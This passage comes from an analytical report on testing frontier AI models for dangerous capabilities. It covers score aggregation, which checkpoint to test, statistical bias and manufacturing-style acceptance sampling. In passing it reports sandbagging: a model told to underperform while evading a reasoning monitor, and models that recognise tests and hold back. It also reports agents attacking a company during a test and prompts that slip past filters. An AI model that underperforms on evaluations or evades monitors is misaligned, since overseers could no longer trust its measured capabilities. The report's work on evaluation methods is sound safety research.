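where s is the safety score and c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At w = 0 the result depends only on behaviour, and at w = 1 only on capability.

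This formula lets a weakness in one term offset a strength in the other. With w = 0.5, a highly capable model that usually behaves safely (s = 90, c = 60) scores 60, and so does a weaker one that often complies with harmful requests (s = 45, c = 20). The index also measures general ability, which may be a poor guide to skill in a specific kind of attack. However, the controls let users see how much the grade depends on the rule. In a survey of 21 users, 14 said they understood how the choice between average and worst case could change a ranking, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

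*FUSE* instead keeps its entries separate, including one for resistance to persistent attackers. The entries have different units, and a high value means more danger for some and less for others, so adding them would be meaningless. In its results for 12 commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, at 69.6 and 69.0 out of 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo never refused and gave milder answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers and gave more severe ones.

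Expected harm also depends on how evaluators count missing answers. Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing for 17% of the harm queries, probably because a separate filter blocked its replies. If the missing answers count as safe, its expected harm is 63.9, the third lowest of the 12 models. If they count as being as severe as its usual answers, its expected harm is 77.2, the highest.

*FUSE* still allows some compensation because its severity score is the sum of four parts, each worth up to 25 points: how complete an answer is, how practical it is, how easily someone could get the resources, and how far it goes beyond public sources. A complete answer that goes far beyond public sources could score 50 out of 100 even if it were impossible to carry out. If practicality is necessary for harm, an "all required" rule would suit these parts better than a sum.

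A regulator also cannot always tell from profiles alone which of two models is more dangerous. The comparison is clear for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is more dangerous than Claude 3 Haiku on every entry. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more knowledge than GPT-3.5-Turbo and gives more severe answers, while also being more resistant to attacks and withholding more, so their profiles do not determine a ranking.

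A regulator could set a separate threshold for each entry and state which combinations require action. For example, high knowledge and severe answers together might call for stronger protection of the model's weights, even if the public version resists attackers well. Such thresholds would need more accurate grading than *FUSE* has now. Its automated judge scored answers 18 points higher than human experts did for severity and 24 points higher for resistance to attack, so its scores are better suited to ranking models than to comparison with a fixed threshold.

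## Which version of the model should count?

One version of a model can reach a threshold that another version does not. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests when it ran without safeguards, but about the same when it ran with them. Testing only the version with safeguards would have missed the improvement.

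| Version | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | What could staff, or a thief, do with a copy before release, and how fast is the ability growing? |
| Helpful-only version | What could the model do if its refusals failed? |
| Release candidate without external filters | What can the model do, and what does it refuse, on its own? |
| Released product with all safeguards | What can a user get from it? |
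| Fine-tuned copy | What could someone turn the model into with further training? |
| Compressed copy | Does a cheaper version keep the ability, and does it still refuse? |
| Later update | Does the old verdict still hold? |

Evaluators who argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability need results from a version that performs as well as it can, usually the helpful-only one, while those who claim that its safeguards work need results from the released product.

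That product may contain more than one model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 with strict safeguards and Mythos 5.2 with looser ones for vetted users. When Fable's filters block a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Suppose the filters block 70% of a test's questions, and that without filters Fable would get 90% right and Opus 50%. The product would score 62%, but a user who finds wordings that get past the filters would have access to the model that scores 90%.

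Compressed copies are usually no more capable than the original, so the original's score is a reasonable upper bound on their success rate in a single attempt. They can still be more dangerous when an attacker has a limited budget. If the original costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker with $1,000 can make 20 attempts and has a 64% chance of at least one success. If a compressed copy costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 4% of the time, the same attacker can make 200 attempts and is nearly certain to succeed at least once.

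### What the developers do

Anthropic tests models repeatedly during training. Its *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers tests of several snapshots with normal safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic took what it calls a conservative approach and included the scores from every snapshot. Many of the dangerous-capability results it published come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

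Reporting the highest score in each domain across snapshots makes sense because later training may make an ability harder to bring out without removing it. But the combined results may not describe any model that exists. If one snapshot scores 70 in biology and 40 in cyber, and another scores 45 and 75, the record shows 70 and 75. This is fine when each domain has its own threshold, but it overstates the danger of an attack that needs both skills from one model.

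By default, the later card for Opus 4.8 instead reports results from the final snapshot with safeguards, although the decision about risk still draws on several release candidates and on trends during training. The published score may therefore not be the highest one Anthropic considered, so readers have to check which version produced it. In September, Anthropic ran its main risk tests on the more permissive configuration of its newest model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Later that month, it used a helpful-only variant to test how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

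OpenAI normally reports results for a helpful-only version in areas where it has trained the model to refuse. But on the human protein test, it used the ordinary version's score of 0.40 because the helpful-only version scored 0.35. Removing refusals evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score. The extra training may change other things about the model, or the difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

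A helpful-only version could also resolve the uncertainty about Astra's tacit-knowledge score. OpenAI could give it the 16 questions that Astra declined to answer in full and count the correct answers.

Comparisons between models need matching versions too. SecureBio found that a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra reached 83% of published performance when it reproduced biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not specify which version of Sol this was. If it was the ordinary version, part of the difference may come from removing refusals.

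Google ran its full set of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on what it called a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. External testers also had an earlier version. Google justified this by saying that its general capability tests had found no material change between that version and the final one. As a precaution, it ran limited extra tests on the final version and found too little evidence of change to require repeating the full set.

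This saves expert time, and a developer that restarted months of testing after every small change might never finish. But general tests can miss a gain in one specialised skill, and a small check can miss even a large gain. Suppose the final version's true score has risen from 50% to 60%. If each version answers 50 separate questions, a standard one-sided test will detect the rise only about a quarter of the time.

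A better check requires evaluators to show that any increase is small, by calculating the largest increase consistent with the data. Suppose the two versions each score 50% on different sets of 200 questions. The 95% upper limit on the increase is then about 8 percentage points. That is reassuring if the earlier version was 15 points below the threshold, but not if it was 5 points below. Giving both versions the same questions would usually lower the limit.

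Testing several versions can also help reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. An unexplained 16-point fall between two checkpoints would be a warning sign even if the monitor missed the sandbagging. Comparing checkpoints wouldn't help if they all underperformed equally. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from several snapshots for sandbagging and refusals, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

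### The best of several noisy scores

Taking the highest score among versions introduces a bias, because the highest score tends to belong to a version that was lucky. If n versions have the same true ability θ, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error SE, then

expected highest score = θ + cₙ × SE,

where cₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. In the table, the true score is 50% and the standard error is 5 percentage points, as it would be for one attempt at each of 100 questions.

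| Versions tested | cₙ | Expected highest score | Chance that the highest score is at least 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 82% |

With a threshold of 55%, a developer will probably raise a false alarm if they test ten equally capable checkpoints, but probably not if they test only one.

The bias is smaller when every version answers the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. In Miller's example from the previous section, the standard error is 5 points in total, and chance variation between attempts would give 4.1 points on its own. If each question is equally hard for every version, the best of five will exceed the true score by about 4.7 points rather than 5.8. Ten attempts per question cut the excess to 1.5 points.

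The bias also shrinks if one version is truly much better than the others, since it will then score highest because of its ability rather than chance. The maximum true score is the right quantity to estimate when any of the versions could cause harm, but the highest observed score overestimates it.

Retesting the top-scoring checkpoint with new attempts removes most of this bias, as it does for prompt wordings. If all five checkpoints have a true score of 50%, the retest will average 50%, however high the first score was. Averaging the two rounds would bring back part of the bias.

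The evaluator may also choose the wrong version. If two checkpoints have true scores of 50% and 54%, and their measured scores have independent standard errors of 5 points, the weaker one will score higher about 29% of the time. Retesting only the higher scorer would then understate the danger, so it is safer to retest every version that scored close to the top.

An evaluator who wants to rule out an ability in every version doesn't need to choose among them. For five versions, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 consecutive failures by each, or 295 attempts in total, with no correction for multiple tests.

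### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how hard it can be to compare checkpoints. The first checkpoint AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this unlikely if the checkpoints were equally good. If chance alone had divided the 9 successes in 20 runs between two groups of ten, the first group would have had three or fewer about 18.5% of the time. A gap at least this large, in either direction, has a probability of about 37%, so the result is quite compatible with no change.

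The result is also compatible with a large improvement. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would produce a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. An evaluator would need more than 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

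The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the attack on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Assuming the older checkpoint failed all of ten runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time if the two were equally capable. Shah concludes from the new tests that capabilities can improve between versions of one model. That is plausible, and both results support it, but neither is strong evidence by itself.

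For some thresholds, the difference between the checkpoints doesn't matter. If the threshold is completing The Last Ones at all, Mythos Preview meets it with three successes. Ten runs are too few to tell whether either checkpoint would meet a threshold of succeeding half the time.

### Models that anyone can retrain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its refusals or train it further in a dangerous field. The relevant version is therefore the most dangerous one that someone could realistically make.

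OpenAI tried to make that version itself before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and for cybersecurity they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

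The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability compared with existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 addresses the threshold directly and is more useful for an inability argument. The comparison with other open models measures how much the release adds to what attackers already have. It is fair only if the other models get the same fine-tuning, because comparing against models without it would overstate what the release adds.

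This kind of test is much more informative than testing the published model as it stands, but it still gives only a lower bound. Attackers may have better training data, and they may get better tools and training methods over the following years. A developer of an open model therefore needs a wider safety margin than a developer who can retest and add safeguards later. The bias of the maximum applies here too, so someone who makes 20 fine-tuned copies and reports the best score should test that copy again.

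### Versions that stay inside the company

Some risks arise before release, so a checkpoint that staff can run, or that can act through tools, needs testing even if it will never be released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted access to them and required alignment tests before internal use.

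For a threshold on automated AI research, the internal version may be the only one that matters. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress, and staff may be using models more capable than those on sale. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

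The acceleration estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about that share, so the part that counts towards the threshold is smaller than the overall figure.

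Anthropic initially judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach this threshold. Its own estimate was 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the trend gave 2 or more. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a developer with these numbers cannot rule out having crossed a threshold of 2. The day after the release, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its policy covers acceleration that it can "observe or expect", so the determination rested on a version it had not yet released.

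Outside evaluators often have to test another version. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. It had also used an early version of Mythos Preview to estimate a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Testing a stronger early version errs on the side of caution, but testing a weaker one may understate what the released model can do, and only a retest can correct that. A developer could also deliberately choose a weak checkpoint.

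### When does an update need a new test?

Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Anthropic has to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Opus 4.8 fell between two already analysed models in capability, so Anthropic could argue that its earlier analysis still applied.

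Rules like these need a fixed reference point. Suppose an update triggers a full test only if it scores at least 5 points above the previous version. Ten updates of 3 points each would raise the score by 30 points without triggering a full test. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would trigger a test at the second update. thezvi sees a similar danger in Anthropic's practice of describing risk as a change from the previous assessment, because each small change is easy to dismiss.

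The EU's Code of Practice allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. One condition is that it must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. With ten independent benchmarks, an equally capable model has about a 0.1% chance of meeting this condition if there is no margin, 18% if the margin is one standard error of the difference, and 79% if it is two.

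Changes outside the model can also matter. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's safety report for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. New tools or longer running times can raise what a model achieves even if its weights stay the same, so they call for a new capability test. A change to filters alone calls for a new safeguard test. In early use, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic considers the two sets of filters equally robust, but Help Net Security attributes that judgement to the company, not to an outside tester.

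Between tests, a safety margin has to cover the progress that nobody is measuring. If an ability doubles every D months and tests are T months apart, the alert threshold should be no higher than

danger level × 2^(−T/D).

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By May 2026, Shah reports, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Suppose the danger level is a 40-hour task and tests are six months apart. The older estimate puts the alert threshold at about 24 hours and the newer one at about 16.5. A model just below 24 hours would not trigger an alert under the older threshold. At the faster rate, its successors would reach 40 hours after three and a half months, and testers would not find out for another two and a half.

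*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* calls this kind of delay a lag in threshold monitoring, and treats it separately from bias in the estimate of danger. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. If tests are T months apart and each detects a crossing with probability d, independently of the others, the average delay is

T × (1/d − 1/2).

Quarterly tests that always detect the ability do so an average of 1.5 months after it appears. If they detect it only 40% of the time, the average delay is 6 months. The second figure assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely in practice because a test that is too weak this quarter will probably still be too weak next quarter.

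Underestimating an ability can cause a much longer delay. If a test measures a model's time horizon at half its true length, evaluators will be one doubling late in noticing that it has crossed a threshold, or 4.7 months at AISI's rate. AISI's estimates for the most capable models differed sevenfold between a small token budget and a larger one. That gap is 2.8 doublings, so evaluators who relied on the small budget could be about 13 months late, even if they tested every new version on the day it was ready.

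## Can lot testing from manufacturing be applied to AI models?

Manufacturers often have to judge thousands of units from a small sample. Their method, acceptance sampling, uses a rule chosen in advance to decide from the sample whether a buyer accepts or rejects a whole batch, called a lot. The rule has two error rates, one for rejecting good lots and one for accepting bad ones. AI developers seldom publish either rate for dangerous-capability tests.

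According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, most of the vocabulary of lot testing comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The US military used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the military would have had no bullets left to ship if it had tested them all, but risked malfunctions in battle if it tested none. The wartime rules became a US military standard, which later became the basis for the international standard ISO 2859.

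### How a sampling plan works

The simplest plan has two numbers. Inspectors draw n units at random and accept the lot if at most c of them are defective. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over x = 0 to c.

A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a lot against p, the proportion of defective units. In a capability test, a "defective" unit would be an attempt on which the model succeeds at the dangerous task. The table gives points on the curves of three plans.

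| True defect rate | n = 59, c = 0 | n = 93, c = 1 | n = 181, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

All three plans accept a lot with a 5% defect rate about 5% of the time, so they protect the buyer equally well at that rate. But the maker's risk of having a good lot rejected varies widely. If a 1% defect rate is acceptable, the smallest plan wrongly rejects 45% of lots with that rate, and the largest rejects 4%.

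In lot testing, the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an acceptable lot, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. For AI models, these correspond to the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a danger. Typical values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk, according to *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (Uhlig, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

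Although each defect represents a dangerous success, allowing a few makes it less likely that grading errors will cause a harmless model to be rejected. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a harmless model will have an apparent defect rate of 1%, and the plan with c = 0 will reject it 45% of the time. Using c = 0 becomes more practical if people verify every recorded success. It is also the natural choice if a true success rate of 1% is already dangerous, though ruling that rate out takes 299 attempts.

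A sampling plan needs two quality levels, one that should pass and one that should fail. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticises US defence tests that use a single number for both, because the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one then add up to 100% at that number. In one of his examples, a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and testers accept it after no more than two failures in 50 trials. A system that fails 10% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing, but one that fails only 5% of the time has just a 54% chance. Most of the AI thresholds in this report are also single numbers, so they don't specify how far below the threshold a model must be before it should reliably pass.

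The chance that an accepted lot is bad differs from both risks because it also depends on how many bad lots come in. Suppose dangerous models succeed at a harmful task in 5% of attempts and other models in 0.1%, and an evaluator uses the plan with 59 attempts. If one model in ten is dangerous, 0.6% of accepted models will be dangerous, but if nine in ten are, 32% will be. A pass on the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as the share of new models that are dangerous rises. Uhlig and colleagues let the maker and the buyer each use their own assumption about incoming quality, which would suit a developer and a regulator who disagree about how many models are dangerous.

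Evaluators also shouldn't copy a plan from a standard table without checking the buyer's risk. Many ISO plans are designed around the quality that should pass, so they mainly protect the maker. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) examined such plans for lots of 1,200 units. When a lot only just passed, the chance that its defect rate exceeded the acceptable level was high, and close to 100% for some plans with small samples.

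Sample size should depend on these risks and hardly at all on the size of the lot. *Statistical Quality Control* describes an old practice of inspecting 10% of every lot and accepting the lot if the sample contained no defects. When 4% of units were defective, this rule accepted 81% of lots of 50 but less than 2% of lots of 1,000. A test of 181 attempts therefore provides the same information about a model's success rate whether the model will answer a million queries or a billion, although the expected number of dangerous answers is a thousand times larger for a billion queries.

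### Two-stage, sequential and skip-lot plans

A two-stage plan saves effort when the first results are clear. For example, inspectors could examine 70 units, accept the lot if none is defective and reject it if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, they examine another 30 and accept the lot only if none of those is defective. This plan has almost the same curve as the one with n = 93 and c = 1, but inspectors examine only about 80 units on average when the defect rate is 1%. A US regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile uses the same approach for inspecting containers. In one case, a first sample of 228 is inconclusive, so inspectors examine 288 more and accept the lot if they find no more than three defects across both samples.

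Sequential plans allow a decision after every unit. The betting method described earlier can rule out a dangerous success rate in this way, and a sequential plan adds a rule for stopping when the results look bad. Suppose a lot with a 1% defect rate should pass and one with a 5% rate should fail, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. The standard plan accepts the lot after 72 sound units if there are no defects, and each defect adds 39 to the number of sound units required. It rejects the lot after two defects in the first eight units or three in the first 48. On average it needs roughly 107 units at a 1% defect rate and 64 at 5%, compared with 181 for a plan with a fixed sample size.

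Skip-lot plans leave some lots uninspected. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of acceptance sampling, introduced them in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In a common version, SkSP-2, inspectors test every lot until i in a row have passed. They then test each lot with probability f and return to testing every lot as soon as a tested lot fails.

The US Army requires a test sample from every lot of ammunition. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) simulates what would happen if a plant with a long record of good quality skipped testing some lots. It compares SkSP-2, an existing skip-lot plan, with its own Bayesian method, which estimates the quality of the next lot and sets the chance of testing it so that the overall risk of accepting a bad lot stays below a chosen limit. In the Bayesian method, older results count for 20% less with each new lot, so skipping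 tests makes the estimate less certain and the next test more likely.

| Simulated production | Bad lots accepted if every lot is tested | SkSP-2 (i = 6, f = 0.1) | Bayesian method (1% risk limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and good | No bad lots | No bad lots; 87% less testing | No bad lots; 51% less testing |
| Erratic, with no trend | 30% | 80%; 70% less testing | 71%; 55% less testing |
| Drifting, with some noise | 16% | 20%; 37% less testing | 17%; 23% less testing |

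Skipping tests worked well when recent lots were a good guide to the next one and badly otherwise. In the erratic case, the Bayesian method accepted 71% of the bad lots despite its 1% limit, partly because the limit applies to the estimated chance that a lot is both bad and accepted. That chance can be small even when most bad lots are accepted, if the estimated share of bad lots is low. Boarnet and Powell advise against any skip-lot testing if accepting more bad lots could seriously harm the user.

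### Average, spread and a limit on each unit

Pharmaceutical testing combines several aggregation rules in one verdict. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) sets quality standards for medicines, and its chapter 905 tests whether the tablets in a batch contain similar doses. In the version official since August 2023, USP's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), laboratories calculate

acceptance value = |M − X̄| + ks,

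where X̄ is the average content as a percentage of the labelled dose, s is the standard deviation, and k is a constant. M equals the average if it lies between 98.5% and 101.5%, and otherwise the nearer end of that range. (A different upper end applies to products whose makers aim for more than 101.5%.)

The laboratory measures 10 tablets and calculates the acceptance value with k = 2.4. The batch passes if the value is at most 15. If not, the laboratory measures 20 more tablets and recalculates the value for all 30 with k = 2.0. The limit is still 15, but every tablet must also contain between 75% and 125% of M.

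USP gives an example of a batch that fails because of one tablet. The first ten tablets had an acceptance value of 15.60, which was over the limit. All 30 tablets together had a value of 14.94, just within the limit, but one tablet contained 73.80% of the labelled dose, below the minimum of 73.875%.

A sample of ten tablets is useful because the test measures amounts rather than counting defects. If it only counted defects, finding none in ten tablets would still be consistent with a defect rate of up to 26%. But the test can miss rare defects. If one tablet in 1,000 is far outside the limits, a sample of 30 contains no such tablet 97% of the time. *Demonstrating Capability to Comply with the Test for Uniformity of Dosage Units*, a standard practice for manufacturers, states that passing the test once gives no statistical assurance about the batch. It sets stricter limits on the average and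 spread, so that a future sample would also be likely to pass.

An AI version could require the average success rate plus k standard deviations to stay below one limit, and the success rate on each task to stay below another. Models A and B from the earlier comparison both average 5%, but A succeeds equally often on every task, while B solves only five of the 100. With k = 2, A scores 5% and B scores about 49%. The rule would flag B, which is dangerous when an attacker can choose the task. But it would clear A, which is the more dangerous of the two when an attacker can retry. The rule therefore suits only threats in which the attacker gets one try.

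### Existing proposals for AI

No published proposal appears to apply lot testing to dangerous capabilities, so the idea is still an untested analogy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that little research has examined whether traditional methods of aggregating risk carry over to frontier AI.

The closest match to manufacturing lot testing is a blog post, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), which covers ordinary work by AI agents. A lot might be one week's software updates from a single automated workflow. People review a random sample, and if it contains too many defects, they review the rest of the lot and audit the workflow's recent output. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies acceptance sampling to batches of labelled data.

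Other proposals test a whole AI system against a preset limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes a simple test of whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen level. With 100 answers and a limit of 5%, the model passes only if at most one answer is bad, so the test is a sampling plan with n = 100 and c = 1. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, and their test case is an automatic braking system.

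Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapt an index from Six Sigma, a quality-control method. For a score that should stay below a limit, the index is

(limit − average) / (upper end of confidence interval − average),

and anything below 1 is unacceptable. Astra's refusal-adjusted ProtocolQA score of 45.37%, against a threshold of 54%, would give an index of about 0.9. The index therefore fails a model whose score is below the threshold when the evidence is too weak. It also grows with the sample, since four times as many questions with the same score would roughly double it to 1.8, so it measures the strength of the evidence as well as the distance from the limit.

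### What would count as a lot?

To apply a sampling plan to an AI model, evaluators have to decide what the units are and draw them at random. The units also have to be exchangeable, meaning that a unit's position in the lot doesn't affect how likely it is to be defective.

| Lot | Unit | Exchangeable? | Random sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of one model | One attempt | Yes for one prompt and setup; otherwise only if prompts are drawn at random | Easy for one prompt, hard for future use |
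| Deployed copies or configurations | One copy or customer's setup | Identical copies pass or fail together; varied setups can be exchangeable | Possible from a complete list |
| Successive checkpoints | One saved version | No, because later versions tend to be more capable | No, because there are few and their order matters |

#### Outputs of one model

Fresh attempts at the same prompt in the same setup are the closest equivalent to units from a factory, and the binomial formula fits them well. Truett notes that the method applies only to a task repeated under the same conditions, because all the samples must come from one population. Combining attempts at different tasks, or with different tools, produces an average that depends on the mixture the evaluator chose.

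A sample meant to represent real use has to come from prompts people haven't sent yet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests that the parties agree on a probability model of the conditions in which an AI system will operate before deciding how much testing it needs. This is feasible for a system with a well-defined job, but much harder for dangerous requests to a general-purpose model, because nobody has a reliable list of what attackers will ask.

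A fresh random sample also reveals little about rare conditions. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested programs that predict how an environment behaves but may leave out a rule that applies only occasionally. In 650 runs, the program scored perfectly on the data used to build it. A new sample of the same size rejected 40 of these programs. The paper concludes that passing the new sample provides no evidence about regions that such samples rarely reach.

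Treating each day's or week's outputs as a separate lot would achieve little if the model stays the same. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a stable process in which 4% of units are defective. Inspectors test five units from each lot of 50 and reject the lot if any of the five is defective. They reject 18.5% of lots, but 3.6% of the units in the accepted lots are still defective. Because the lots differ mainly by chance, the decision to accept or reject should apply to the process that made them, which here is the model.

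#### Copies and configurations

Testing 59 identical copies of a model, with the same weights, software and settings, is no better than testing one copy 59 times. A prompt that reliably works on one copy will work on all of them. A developer needs to know whether the copies are still identical to the tested version, which is relatively easy to check.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes such a check for models that outsiders can only query. It looks for prompts where the original model is equally likely to output any of a few tokens, because even a small change to the model usually makes it output only one of them. If the original has two such tokens and the changed model always outputs the same one, comparing ten samples from each will miss the change at most 0.1% of the time. If the model hasn't changed, the check will falsely report a change at most 0.4% of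 the time. The check can show that the old verdict may no longer apply, but not whether the change is dangerous.

Customers' configurations vary, and they are the best candidate for the equivalent of a manufacturing lot. A developer with 10,000 business customers could list their combinations of instructions, tools and filter settings, draw 59 at random, and test whether the safeguards hold in each. If they hold in all 59, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the configurations are defective. This is a useful check on how customers set up their systems, but almost 500 configurations could still be defective.

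#### Successive checkpoints

Manufacturers reduce inspection after a series of good lots because a stable process will probably produce another good lot. Successive versions of an AI model, however, can all pass while capability rises towards the threshold, which makes the next version more likely to cross it. Skipping tests because earlier versions passed would then mean not testing the versions most likely to fail.

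If a developer released a version every month and tested each with a probability of one in ten, it would wait ten months on average for the next test. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so at that rate it would more than quadruple during the wait. Skip-lot plans return to full testing only after a test finds a bad lot, and by then the developer could already have released a dangerous model.

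A better approach is to treat every release as a separate lot with its own test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents tests of this kind for AI agents in ordinary business use. They are meant for cases like a customer-support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% because a provider changed the underlying model without notice. Detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the fall. In the paper's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%. The same tests could detect a rise in a dangerous skill.

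### An attacker does not choose at random

Acceptance sampling limits the share of defective units. That share matters to a buyer who receives units at random, but an attacker searches for the defective ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 reliably produces dangerous help. A random sample of 59 prompts has a 94% chance of containing none of them, and an ordinary user who sends one prompt has a 0.1% chance of hitting one. An attacker who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a skilled attacker may need far fewer.

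A defective bullet misfires once, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards keeps working until the developer fixes the problem. The harm therefore depends on whether such a prompt exists and how hard it is to find, not on what share of all prompts it represents.

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to show that no defective unit exists. If a list of 1,000 prompts contains one dangerous prompt, an evaluator has to test 950 of them for a 95% chance of including it. There are far too many possible prompts to test this way, so safeguard tests need testers who search as an attacker would.

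Levy and Perl accept this limit. They use a tool that treats failures as random, as aviation engineers do, and that does not cover coordinated attacks. This may be reasonable for accidents, but a threshold for deliberate misuse needs a different kind of evidence.

Searching is less of a problem in a pure capability test with a fixed task and setup, because the attacker can only retry, and the limits for repeated attempts already account for that.

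Lot testing in manufacturing also assumes that inspection doesn't change the units. This assumption fails if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, because its attempts in the test are then not a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Running more attempts of the same recognisable test would only make evaluators more confident in an underestimate of the model's capabilities.

### What evaluators can borrow

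The most useful practice to borrow is stating both error rates. Instead of a single threshold, a developer could say that a model with a 1% success rate should pass 95% of the time and one with a 5% success rate should pass at most 5% of the time. Anyone could then calculate that the test needs about 181 attempts and that a model passes if it succeeds no more than four times. A developer that could run only 59 attempts would have to accept more false alarms or a weaker claim about safety, and readers could see which it had chosen.

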